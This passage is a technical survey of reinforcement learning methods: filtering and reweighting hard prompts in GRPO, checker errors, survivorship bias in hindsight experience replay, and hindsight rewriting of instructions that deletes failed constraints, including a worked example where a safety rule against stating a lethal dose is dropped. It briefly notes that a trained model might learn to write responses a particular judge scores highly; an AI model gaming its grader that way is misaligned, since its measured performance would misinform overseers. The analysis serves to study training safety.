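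*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often such a filter removed prompts across five GRPO runs, with eight attempts each time a prompt appeared. Using difficulty labels from earlier work, it found that the filter discarded 68.2% of appearances for "unlearnable" prompts, 53.2% for learnable ones and 21.3% for easy ones. Yet all 156 "unlearnable" prompts contributed to at least one update across the five runs. Over a fifth of them contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly, so missing signal can't fully explain their difficulty.

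A filter does more harm if it affects which prompts the model attempts later. GRESO, one of the methods that *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) reviews, becomes more likely to skip a prompt each time the prompt produces another uniform group in a row. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 will usually have a long run of failures and so lose some of the attempts it needs. *ReNCE* (2026) instead lets failed prompts return, so the model can try them again after it has improved.

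There are good reasons to drop some all-fail prompts. In *LongZero* (2026), a model wrote its own questions about long documents, and the questions it always failed were often defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same thing. Keeping uniform groups can also have a side effect in the many systems that penalize moving too far from the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that this penalty drives the update on uniform groups, so these prompts mainly keep the model close to its starting point. The effect on accuracy may be small either way. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 71.2% without the filter and 70.6% with it.

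### Giving hard prompts more weight

Tajwar and colleagues derived MaxRL, a small change to standard training, from the log objective. REINFORCE adds up the score gradients of the right answers and divides by the number of attempts, whereas MaxRL divides by the number of right answers. MaxRL also subtracts the average score gradient of all the answers to reduce noise. Unlike Tong and colleagues' correction, it needs no extra attempts.

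MaxRL was first tested on image classification, where a program can compute log p, the log of the pass rate, exactly. The model sampled a label and got a reward of 1 if it was correct. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting pass rate, even with many attempts per image. MaxRL came closer to exact training on log p as the number of attempts grew.

The largest gains came on mazes. The researchers trained a small model on a million different mazes and varied the number of attempts per maze from 4 to 128. They compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. MaxRL with 4 attempts beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

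The mathematics experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 problems with 16 attempts per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. The difference was clearest in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. GRPO's pass@k was weaker at large k, while MaxRL improved on the original model in seven of eight comparisons. During training, the MaxRL models also found at least one right answer to a larger share of the problems. The claim about hard requirements depends on this kind of evidence, because a model with a better pass@k at large k can solve problems that the other model practically never solves.

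Heckel and colleagues found that the benefit of favouring hard prompts depends on where training starts. They tried several formulas that do this, including Linear-R, which puts a weight of 1/p on ∇p and 1−p on the difference. In their first task, a model with 3 billion parameters had to combine given numbers into a target value. Accuracy began at about 2.5%, and the methods performed alike until it reached about 74%. GRPO and RLOO then levelled off, while Linear-R and Plateau-R went on to about 80%. When the methods diverged, many prompts still had very low pass rates, so the extra weight still had hard prompts to act on. Three separate runs of Linear-R gave similar results.

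The gain disappeared when the model already had supervised training on reasoning. On MATH, all the methods rose from 0.38 to between 0.53 and 0.56, and they were also about equal on a second mathematics set. By step 90 on MATH, almost no prompts had a low but nonzero pass rate, and the remaining failures were mostly prompts where every attempt failed. Davis and Recht's indifference to the choice of function therefore fits models that start out fairly good, but not models that start near zero.

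One of the formulas, Uniform-R, gives every prompt the same weight on the difference. The hard prompt then counts as much as the medium one, which is five times its relative weight under GRPO. Yet Uniform-R also levelled off at about 74%. It gives full weight even to prompts the model has nearly mastered, so reducing the weight on easy prompts may matter as much as increasing it on hard ones.

Heckel and colleagues also explain why GRPO can be a sensible choice. In their simplified model, the pass rate rises at a speed proportional to the weight on the difference. For a fixed total weight, their formulas imply that raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 1.9 units of training time under GRPO, 2.3 under RLOO and 2.7 under Linear-R. But updates at low pass rates need more attempts, because successes are rare. If the number of attempts per unit of training time is proportional to 1/p, where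 p is the pass rate, the relative totals are 25, 50 and 18, so Linear-R needs the fewest attempts. The simplified model treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't measure what other prompts lose.

### An adjustable weight and graded rewards

Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, make the weight adjustable. Their method divides credit within a group in proportion to exp(R/τ), where R is an answer's reward and τ is a setting called the temperature. For large groups, the weight on ∇p is

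$$w_\tau(p)=\frac{e^{1/\tau}-1}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 0.1, the hard prompt gets 50 times the weight of the medium one, almost exactly the same ratio as under the log objective. At τ = 0.3 it gets 11 times the weight, and at τ = 1 less than twice. The weight also stays bounded for prompts the model nearly always solves, whereas GRPO's weight on ∇p grows without limit as p approaches 1.

They measured how updates were divided among prompts of different difficulty when a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K. Prompts with pass rates of at least 0.9 accounted for 36.4% of the total under GRPO and 10.0% under their method. Most of the difference went to prompts of medium difficulty. The share for prompts with pass rates below 0.2 rose only from 4.7% to 7.3%. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.8% on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 58.1% on a number puzzle and from 50.9% to 51.8% on a harder mathematics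 set. These gains are modest, and because they are overall averages, they don't show whether accuracy improved on the hardest problems.

All of this assumes answers are either right or wrong. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the log objective to graded rewards by treating every reward level as a separate pass mark. Its method, TailRL, raises the average log-probability of exceeding a randomly chosen mark. At each mark, it splits one unit of credit equally among the answers that exceed that mark. If four answers earn 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, all four share the credit for marks below 0.2, and the best answer gets all the credit for higher marks. The first three get 0.05 each and the best gets 0.85, a ratio of 17 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 for the rewards.

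Graded rewards can reduce the all-fail problem, since failed answers may still differ in quality. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained models to find the shortest path through a maze, with partial credit for getting closer to the goal. Some models began with a success rate of 0.01%. GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably from the weakest starting points, while TailRL did. With higher starting success rates, the three methods performed about equally.

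Partial credit is also risky because a failed program with the right structure is not necessarily close to a correct one. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a model to write and solve its own formally checked programming tasks, and found in exploratory runs that partial rewards for the right structure repeatedly worsened the final results.

A second TailRL experiment shows that favouring rare high rewards can make a model less reliable. The model rewrote slow programs and earned a reward equal to the speed-up, or zero if the new program was incorrect. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original, which was correct more than 98% of the time and earned a reward of about 1. The model trained with TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92, but its programs were correct less often. The lower correctness was worthwhile under this reward because an incorrect program earned only about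 1 less than a copy. If correctness had been the safety requirement, TailRL's emphasis on rare high rewards would have made the model violate it more often.

### What the extra weight costs

Yang notes that when one answer out of eight is right, MaxRL's formula gives it an advantage of +7 and each wrong answer −1. GRPO gives about +2.6 and −0.4. Under MaxRL, the model therefore learns about a hard prompt from occasional large updates that depend on a single success. Yang suggests that the optimizer, which averages over recent updates, may carry such an update through later steps in which the prompt gives no signal. Yang's early runs, which weren't a controlled comparison, showed no large or consistent difference in performance between the two formulas.

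Noise in the updates can cancel the benefit. Heckel and colleagues also tested normalized rejection sampling, which has nearly the same average update as Linear-R but ignores the wrong answers. On the number task, it did much worse than every other method, including GRPO. Hernandez and colleagues warn that low temperatures raise the variance and need tighter limits on how far each update can move the model. More attempts per prompt reduce the noise, as Tajwar and colleagues found with MaxRL.

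The extra weight also magnifies the checker's mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports on a learned checker that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers in one test and rejected 39.2% of right ones. At those rates, it would accept about 3,040 right answers and 100 wrong ones in 10,000 attempts at the medium prompt, but about 61 right answers and 198 wrong ones in 10,000 attempts at the hard prompt. About three-quarters of the accepted answers to the hard prompt would be wrong, and a 1/p weight would multiply their effect.

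A lenient checker creates the opposite problem. Another model in the same review accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. With that model as the checker, the hard prompt would seem to have a pass rate of about 34%, so a method that looks for rare successes would no longer treat it as hard.

How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes arithmetic experiments in which systematic false positives could make training collapse, while random ones only made it plateau. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that its results don't show false positives to be inherently worse than false negatives. The arithmetic above implies that a 1/p weight makes the problem worse, but this conclusion still needs a direct experiment. It matters for disguised harmful requests, which often have to be graded by judging intent rather than by checking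 for an exact answer.

### Requirements the model usually meets

The log objective gives little weight to prompts the model usually passes, much as Prop2Diff left few training examples for requirements the model usually meets. On the second measure, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.99 gets 0.2 times the weight of the medium prompt under GRPO, 0.04 times under REINFORCE and 0.02 times under log p. Relative to the medium prompt, log p therefore gives the hard prompt ten times as much weight as GRPO does, but gives this easy prompt a tenth as much.

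Some systems remove prompts that the model usually passes. *ReNCE* permanently drops those with a measured pass rate above 0.8, and POLARIS, a method described in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, drops those above 0.9 at the end of each training stage. This saves computing time in mathematics, but applying the same rules to safety prompts would remove them while the model could still be failing up to one time in five under *ReNCE* or one time in ten under POLARIS.

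Pass@k is also the wrong measure for such a requirement, because one harmful answer in k attempts can be enough to cause damage even if the rest are refusals. It suits mathematics, where a developer who can check the answers needs only one of them to be right.

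## Hindsight replay in robots: why the learner underestimates danger

Extra weight doesn't help with a task the learner never succeeds at. Hindsight Experience Replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, relabels such failures as successes at other goals, and robots trained with it learned tasks they couldn't learn without it. But when chance decides whether a dangerous move succeeds, the relabeled attempts mostly show the times it did, so the learner underestimates the danger.

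### How replay makes rare rewards usable

The method builds on Q-learning, an older technique for estimating how good each action is. The Q-value Q(s,a,g) is the total reward a robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible toward goal g, with later rewards counting for less. It satisfies

$$Q(s,a,g)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s',g)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g)\right]$$

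Here s′ is the state that follows the action, R is the reward for arriving there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts reward for each step of delay. The expectation averages over everything that might happen after the action, including accidents.

The robot first attempts a goal. The algorithm stores each step in a memory called the replay buffer, recording the state, action, next state, goal and reward. It then picks a few states that the robot reached later in the same attempt and stores the step again with each of these as the goal, recalculating the reward to match. Finally, it draws random records from the buffer and adjusts its Q-values to fit the Bellman equation. Changing the goal in a record seems harmless because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions do to the world.

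In Andrychowicz and colleagues' simplest test, the learner had to turn a row of bits into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time. It got a reward of −1 at every step until the pattern matched. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so a learner that starts by flipping bits at random will practically never see a match. A standard Q-learning network solved the task for up to 13 bits, and the same network with hindsight replay solved it for up to 50.

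They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was in the right place. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with replay and none of them without it. On a physical arm, the pick-and-place program succeeded in two of five trials at first, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with small random errors added to its observations.

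Performance was best with four or eight relabeled records for each original one. It fell beyond eight because too few records kept the original goal. Only those original records show the robot failing to reach its goal, which matters much more when outcomes depend partly on chance.

### Only the survivors get the label

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) uses a small grid in which the short path to the goal runs through a risky square, where the robot has a 75% chance of getting stuck. If the robot crosses the square, its later states lie beyond it, and replay can use them as goals. If the robot gets stuck, the only later state is the square itself, so replay relabels the attempt as a success at reaching the square. The robot therefore crossed every time in the relabeled records whose goal lies beyond the square, even though its actual chance of crossing is only 25%.

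Schramm and colleagues call this survivorship bias, and their Proposition 1 gives its size. Leaving out the goal that the robot was pursuing and the number of steps left, on which replay's choice of goal also depends, it states that

$$f(s'\mid s,a,g_r)=\frac{f(g_r\mid s')}{f(g_r\mid s,a)}\;f(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here $g_r$ is the goal written on the record, and the last factor, $f(s'\mid s,a)$, is the true probability of the next state, $s'$. The left side is how often $s'$ follows among records labelled with $g_r$. The fraction between them is the bias ratio. It equals the probability that replay chooses $g_r$ given that the robot reached $s'$, divided by the probability that it chooses $g_r$ before the next state is known.

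Suppose that after the robot crosses the risky square, replay picks a certain goal on the far side with probability q. Replay never picks that goal after a stop, and the robot has a 25% chance of crossing, so the probability before the outcome is known is 0.25q. The ratio is q/(0.25q) = 4 for a crossing and zero for a stop, which raises the apparent chance of crossing from 25% to 100%.

The records that keep their original goal reduce this bias. Suppose the robot always aims for the same goal, there are eight relabeled records per original, and q is one half. Then 62.5% of the records labelled with that goal show a crossing, which is still far above 25%. In general, with k relabeled records per original, the odds of failure in this mix are the true odds divided by 1 + kq, which is five here.

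An error of that size can change the robot's route. Suppose the risky path takes four steps, a safe one takes eight, and γ is 0.825, as in Schramm and colleagues' grid. If reaching the goal earns 1, the safe path is worth about 0.21 and the risky one about 0.12. With the inflated crossing rate, the risky path's estimated value rises to 0.29. In the actual grid, the robot trained with hindsight replay took the short, dangerous path and succeeded less often than a robot trained with ordinary Q-learning, which took the longer route.

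### Where the bias arises and where it vanishes

A year earlier, Blier and Ollivier (2021) had proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that replay can go wrong in this way in any environment with finitely many states, if one action is added that sends the learner to a random state and freezes it there permanently. With 1,000 states, this action reaches a given goal about once in 1,000 tries. But every later state in the attempt is the one where the learner landed, so replay records the action as a good way to get there. Their theorem states that if replay settles on stable Q-values, they are too high for the freeze action, for every goal and in every state where the learner isn't yet frozen. In their experiments, the learner came to choose the freeze action every time.

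They also proved that replay is unbiased, and the true Q-values are stable under its average update, if the environment is deterministic and the learner can reach every target from every starting state. In a deterministic environment, the current state and action allow only one next state. Knowing which goal the robot later reached can't make that state any more or less likely, so the bias ratio is 1.

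This helps explain why replay worked so well on simulated robot arms, which behave predictably. It also means that replay makes the learner underestimate a danger only if the robot sometimes escapes it. If the robot falls into a pit every time it tries to cross, replay has no records of successful crossings to make the pit look safe.

Blier and Ollivier offered unbiased alternatives that don't relabel goals in this way. Their algorithms calculate a rare reward's average contribution directly, rather than waiting for the reward to occur, by raising the value of whichever goal the current state satisfies. These algorithms coped with the freeze action, but their updates were noisier, and they failed to learn to push a box with a robot arm, a task that replay could learn. In 2021, then, developers who wanted an accurate estimate of risk had to give up much of what made replay useful.

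### Restoring the missing failures

Schramm and colleagues wanted to keep the relabeling but remove the bias. They first separated two goals that ordinary replay treats as one. The policy goal, $g_\pi$, guides the robot's actions, and the reward goal, $g_r$, is used to score them. Their Q-value, $Q(s,a,g_r,g_\pi)$, estimates how much reward the robot would collect for $g_r$ while pursuing $g_\pi$. Replay changes only the reward goal. The algorithm can then separately learn how likely each place is to turn up as a later state when the robot is heading for $g_\pi$.

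In theory, the separation alone removes most of the bias. If goals are points in a continuous space, the robot almost never lands exactly on its policy goal, so records in which the two goals match come almost entirely from unrelabeled attempts and are unbiased. But a neural network also generalizes from nearby goals, and the overoptimistic values for those can inflate its estimates for matching goals.

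The second step is an importance weight, a factor that makes a record count for more or less to compensate for how often it turns up. The obvious choice is to divide by the bias ratio, but this fails when the ratio is zero. No weight can bring back a stopped robot that never appears under the far-side goal. Schramm and colleagues therefore draw a small share α of reward goals at random from the whole goal space, regardless of where the robot went. In the same shortened notation as before, the weight is

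$$W=\frac{f(g_r\mid s,a)}{\alpha f(g_r\mid s,a)+(1-\alpha)f(g_r\mid s')}$$

With α at 1%, a crossing gets a weight of about 0.25 and a stop gets a weight of 100. Stops are rare under this label because they appear only with randomly drawn goals, but their larger weight brings the weighted average back to exactly 25% crossings and 75% stops.

Weights as large as 100 make training erratic, so Schramm and colleagues clipped them to the range from 1/(1+c) to 1+c. Performance was best with c at about 0.3, which keeps weights between 0.77 and 1.3. Clipping brings back some of the bias. In the example, it would raise the weight on a lucky crossing from 0.25 to 0.77. They found the remaining bias negligible in most of their environments once c was above 1, so the best-performing setting makes learning steadier but leaves some error in the estimate of risk.

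They compared the method with ordinary replay on a range of tasks involving chance.

| Task | Ordinary replay | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a risky square | Takes the dangerous path | Takes the safe path |
| Freeze action | Always freezes, and fails | Learns to reach the goal |
| Car at a traffic light | Runs the red light | Waits for the light to change |
| Throwing a ball, with a 50% chance of wind | 55% success | 75% success |
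| Navigation past a possible obstacle, simulated | About 50% | Near 100% |
| The same navigation on a physical robot | 4 of 10 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

In the navigation task, a short route was sometimes blocked. Both robots took it when it was open. When it was blocked, the robot trained with ordinary replay drove into the obstacle repeatedly, while the other hit it once and then went around. The physical result is weak evidence because a difference of two goals in ten could easily be chance. The physical robot also repeated a sequence of actions planned in simulation, so it could not react to what happened. The simulated results are more convincing. On deterministic robot-arm tasks the two methods performed equally well, as expected from Blier and Ollivier's theorem, so the correction did not reduce performance where there was no bias to correct.

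Each update of the method needed about 2.5 times as many neural network evaluations as ordinary replay, although running the simulations usually took up most of the training time. The proof relies on the Markov assumption that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. The throwing task broke this assumption because the wind was set at the start of each attempt and then stayed the same. The method underestimated its rewards on this task, though it still beat ordinary replay. A robot with a hidden fault, or a road with ice that the sensors can't detect, would also break the assumption.

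*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) offers an earlier and simpler correction. It multiplies the rewards on original and relabeled records by different constants, so that relabeled successes count for more. This sped up learning on two simulated arm tasks. But *ARCHER* addresses a different error. The robot might not have chosen the same actions if the relabeled goal had been its real one. Making relabeled rewards larger doesn't restore the failures missing from the records, and for a risky square it would probably make the lucky crossings look even better.

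### What has followed since 2025

Hindsight replay remains in wide use. *GCHR* (2025) builds on it and notes that relabeled records receive positive rewards by construction. *SUN* (2026) uses it because a learner early in training has almost nothing but failures to learn from, and training needs both successes and failures. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) finds a more severe version of the problem in a related method that uses no Q-values and trains the robot to copy its relabeled actions, so the robot gets only positive examples. The proposed remedy also teaches the robot what its actions failed to achieve relative to the original goal.

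Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found a bias similar to survivorship bias in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to distinguish goals that an action led to from goals reached in other attempts. If a fall or collision ends an attempt, the algorithm can draw goals only from the steps before it. It treats those steps as the whole future, so a robot that falls after ten steps supplies as many positive examples per action as one that stays upright for 500.

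They measure what is missing with a quantity called survival mass. For an attempt with L steps left before failure, it is

$$\hat Z=1-\gamma^{L}$$

With γ at 0.99, the value they used, this is about 0.10 for the robot that falls after ten steps and 0.99 for the one that lasts 500. The standard method in effect scales both up to 1, which exaggerates the short attempt about tenfold. Early in training, when most attempts end in a fall, this can trap the robot in behaviour that leads to more falls. Later it can produce robots that rush to the goal and collapse just after reaching it.

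Li and colleagues' correction multiplies each example's contribution by its survival mass, and adds the logarithm of the predicted survival mass to the score that the robot uses to choose actions. It needs only a signal that an attempt ended in failure, not a description of the danger. In nine of 12 simulated tasks, the corrected robots spent clearly more time at the goal than the uncorrected ones, and in the other three they spent at least about as much. Li and colleagues reduced ground friction to make walking robots fall more often, so the gains show how much the correction helps when failure is common, but not how well it handles rare accidents.

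Luck also misleads robots that learn from a fixed collection of old attempts. *OGBench* (2024), a set of tests for this kind of learning, includes a maze with black holes that send the robot to a random exit. One exit is a dead end, which *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes as a penalty on "lucky" optimism. In one version of the maze, none of six methods averaged more than 44%. Optimism may not be the cause, since five of the six scored zero in a giant maze with no black holes.

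Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) address this optimism in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They call a route a "path mirage" if it looks reliable because a few recorded attempts succeeded by luck. Their method finds the points where recorded attempts diverge unpredictably, then judges a move toward such a point by all the places the attempts went next, not just the best one. They report large gains over earlier methods on long tasks involving chance. In one large maze without black holes, the method scored 90%, slightly below the best competitor's 93%.

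The planner drops a move if even one recorded branch leads to a state from which the goal is unreachable, because that branch makes the move's average cost infinite. It therefore treats a dead end on one branch in three the same as a dead end on one in a thousand. This suits a robot that nobody can retrieve, but it could leave the robot with no route if every route carries some small risk.

### A misjudged risk, not a hard goal

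Replay is one of the more effective ways to reach hard goals, as the jump from 13 bits to 50 illustrates, and nothing above shows that it neglects them. But it can miss a hard goal that the robot rarely or never reaches by accident, or one that the robot reaches but replay does not use as a label. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* addresses the second problem by using every step to update the values for every goal, reached or not. On a version of the survival game Craftax with 512 goals, this did much better on hard goals than ordinary replay, but even when combined with a standard learner, it almost never made an iron pickaxe after a billion steps. The method should also avoid survivorship bias, because the outcome of an attempt no longer determines which goals the algorithm learns about, but the experiments did not test this.

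In the grid, replay loses the requirement to stay off the risky square. That requirement is easy to meet, because the robot can take the longer path, just as the car can wait for the light to change. The error is in the robot's estimate of what will happen if it takes the risk. Replay has no failed requirement to delete, as it would when relabeling a written instruction, because the goal never mentioned the square.

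The remedies that worked for hard mathematics questions would therefore do little here. Ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many crossings and stops, and replay would select from them in the same way. Giving more weight to relabeled successes could make the learner underestimate danger even more. To correct this, training has to include the missing failures by keeping more of the original goals, drawing some goals regardless of outcome, or recording how soon each attempt ended.

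The grid experiment also includes the kind of control needed to make a case against self-generated curricula. Robots were trained with ordinary Q-learning and with replay on the same grid with the same hazard, and only the replay-trained robot took the dangerous path. The relabeling caused this difference, since neither forgetting nor a lack of dangerous situations in training can explain it. However, ordinary Q-learning is not a general substitute because it learns so little on larger tasks.

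Rare dangers need particular care when an accident is much worse than missing the goal. With the mix of records in the earlier example, a hazard that strikes 1% of the time would appear to strike about 0.2% of the time. If an accident only stops the robot from reaching the goal, this error hardly matters, because it raises the apparent success rate only from 99% to 99.8%. But suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and an accident is worth −50. Ignoring delay, the risky route is then worth 0.49 on average but appears to be worth about 0.90, so the robot would choose it over a safe detour worth 0.80.

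## Hindsight rewriting of instructions: deleting the constraints a response failed

Hindsight replay, when applied to written instructions, can delete the requirements that a response failed to meet and keep the rest. No other method so literally removes what a model can't do. Yet in the main experiments with language models, hindsight replay made the models better at meeting all the constraints in an instruction.

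*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earliest version for language models, which changed the instruction rather than deleting constraints from it. The researchers told a model to "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If the answer was wrong, they changed the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" and trained the model on that instruction paired with the same answer. They also trained it to make each answer less likely under the questions and instructions that belonged to other answers. Across 12 reasoning tasks, FLAN-T5-large, a small model, averaged about 11 points more than when it trained only on its correct answers. On tracking five swapped objects, it began at 15.6%, stayed there with correct answers only, and reached 61.2% with relabeling. On sorting words alphabetically,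 it began at 1.1%, and both methods reached only 3.4%.

### How Hindsight instruction Replay works

Zhang and colleagues, a different team, developed Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), the method mentioned at the start that deletes the constraints a response failed. They collected nearly 17,000 instructions with at least five constraints each and about seven on average. A simple rule can check about 62% of these constraints, which the paper calls "hard". Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judges the rest, such as whether the style is right.

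Each instruction goes through five steps:

1. The model writes six responses. A response earns 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.
2. The program scores the failed responses and picks the best two.
3. For each of the two, it deletes from the instruction every constraint that the response failed.
4. It gives the response a reward of 1 for the shortened instruction.
5. The model trains on the six original pairs and the two rewritten pairs together.

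The second step scores each response by adding its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was as it wrote, to λ times the share of constraints the response met. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% each training step, so it reaches about 23 after 50 steps and 263 after 100. HiR therefore favours unusual responses early in training, then shifts towards those that came close to meeting the whole instruction.

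The training objective adds the average over the six original pairs to the average over the two rewritten pairs, so each rewritten pair counts three times as much as an original one.

### Five constraints, one of them rarely met

Suppose the instruction asks for a leaflet about a sleeping pill and sets five constraints. Four concern length and layout, and the model meets each 90% of the time. The fifth forbids stating a lethal dose, and the model meets it only 5% of the time. If the constraints are independent, the responses divide as follows.

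| Constraints the response meets | Share of responses | Averaged reward | Instruction if HiR replays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.3% | 1 | Not replayed |
| All except safety | 62.3% | 0.8 | Safety constraint deleted |
| Neither safety nor all of the others | 32.7% | 0.6 or less | Safety and other constraints deleted |
| Safety, but not all of the others | 1.7% | 0.8 or less | Safety constraint kept |

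If HiR replayed every failed response, it would pair 95% of all responses with rewritten instructions that omit the safety constraint. It replays only two failures per instruction, but if it picks them without regard to which constraint they failed, about 98% of the rewritten instructions will lack the safety constraint. HiR's growing preference for responses that meet nearly all the constraints hardly changes this, because about 98% of the responses that meet exactly four constraints fail the safety constraint.

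The six attempts yield an average of 0.2 full successes, and HiR adds two artificial ones, so about nine in ten of the rewarded examples have an instruction that no longer mentions safety.

The alternatives have problems too. With the strict reward alone, 82% of groups of six contain no success. An averaged reward gives some credit to almost every response, including 0.8 to those that break only the safety rule. (The remedies for averaged rewards are a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

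### Results on seven benchmarks

If deleting constraints taught a model to ignore them, the model should meet all the constraints in an instruction less often after training. Zhang and colleagues measured how often models met every constraint (strict accuracy) on seven benchmarks. The table gives their percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Random replay" is HiR with the replayed responses chosen at random.

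| Benchmark | Before training | Strict reward | Averaged reward | Random replay | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| IFBench | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| CFBench | 57.5 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| InfoBench | 49.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 53.6 | 54.6 |
| ComplexBench | 49.1 | 50.9 | 50.3 | 51.7 | 53.3 |
| MulDimIF | 51.4 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 78.1 | 79.4 |
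| FollowBench | 61.5 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 65.1 |

HiR beat training with either ordinary reward on every benchmark. Random replay did too, which suggests that much of the gain came from rewriting instructions. The selection rule added a point or two, except on FollowBench, where it did slightly worse than random replay. The best FollowBench result, 66.7%, came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The preferred responses came from GPT-5, a much stronger model, and the same training lowered the IFEval score to 66.9%.

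FollowBench with this model was the only exception. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and HiR had the best score in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The weaker Llama model gained the most on IFEval, from 71.2% to 83.6%, while Qwen3-4B rose from 83.4% to 86.3%.

Some of these gains are more reliable than others. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the judge in both training and testing, so a model could have learned to write responses that this judge scores highly. This can't explain the gains on IFEval, where programs can check the responses. The large gain on MulDimIF is partly due to training on some instructions from the same source.

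The results are evidence against the worry that deleting constraints teaches a model to ignore them, but they are much weaker evidence about constraints the model rarely satisfies. After training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed about 100 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and every prompt with a very hard constraint could be among them. In the leaflet example, a model that perfected the four layout rules but learned nothing about safety, the most important constraint, would still raise its strict accuracy by half, from 3.3% to 5%.

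Breaking down the results by how often the model met each constraint before training would settle the matter, but the researchers didn't do this. MulDimIF has four levels of difficulty, but the published score combines them. The closest evidence is a chart of how accuracy on individual MulDimIF problems changed as Llama-3.2-3B trained. With HiR, accuracy rose fairly smoothly from low to high. With the averaged reward, it rose quickly on a few problems and kept fluctuating on others. This is encouraging, but the chart covers only a subset of the problems and doesn't separate the constraints within them.

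### Why the model doesn't learn to ignore constraints

The likely reason is that the original instruction stays in the training data with a reward of 0. Write q for the original instruction, q′ for the shortened one and y for the replayed response. Zhang and colleagues show that, with some simplifications, the part of the objective that concerns y is

$$\alpha\,\pi(y\mid q')-\beta\,\pi(y\mid q)$$

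Here π is the probability the model gives to the response (roughly, averaged over its words), and α and β are positive. Training makes the leaflet with the lethal dose more likely when the instruction doesn't mention doses and less likely when it forbids them. The response is the same in both cases, so the model can tell the cases apart only by the words of the deleted constraint.

HiR might therefore draw a model's attention to the deleted constraints. In the two examples the researchers print, models trained with HiR attend more to words such as "capital letters" and "JSON format" than models trained with the averaged reward. But the researchers didn't test the explanation directly by removing the original pairs and keeping the rewritten ones.

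*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It takes failed attempts by language-model agents, which carry out tasks by using websites and other software, and relabels them with new goals. Qwen2.5-7B completed 17.8% of unseen web tasks after training on the agent's real successes alone, and 24.0% after training on the relabeled attempts as plain successes. Adding preference training that favoured the new goal over the original one for the same attempt raised the figure to 26.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the relabeled successes, and the rest from the contrast between the two goals.

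The contrast teaches the model that a response doesn't fit an instruction, but it doesn't supply a response that does. The model still has to produce a leaflet that meets all five constraints, by luck or by combining skills it learned separately.

### Evidence from robots that follow written instructions

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the match between instruction and behaviour matters. In its opening example, a robot is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead. No one recorded what the robot accomplished, so a vision-language model, which takes images and text, infers it from a video.

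Such a model will usually produce some description, even of an accidental twitch. The researchers therefore give it a list of the objects in the scene and let it answer "Nothing" if the robot did nothing of interest. The model proposes one new instruction for a group of eight attempts, based on a randomly chosen failure. The researchers then use a separate query to check whether each attempt fulfilled that instruction, scoring it 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for unsure. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option made learning less efficient.

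As in HiR, the original task stays in training with its original reward. The relabeled attempts add a second term to the objective, and the researchers cap that term so that a few bad labels can't dominate an update. They relabel a group only if its average reward on the original task is below 0.8.

On simulated tasks that differed from the robot's demonstrations, the method took about 6 training steps to match the performance GRPO reached after 30. On a physical robot, the success rate rose from zero to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO, though each method had only one training run. The robot had never accomplished the target task, so here relabeling made a very hard requirement reachable.

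The researchers then examined a simulated robot that had to close a microwave. Early in training it often moved a mug instead, and the method rewarded some of those attempts under new instructions such as "Put the mug inside the microwave". This did not make the robot confuse the two tasks. By the end of training, it succeeded 94% of the time and no longer went for the mug when told to close the microwave. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts but left the movements and rewards unchanged, success fell to zero.

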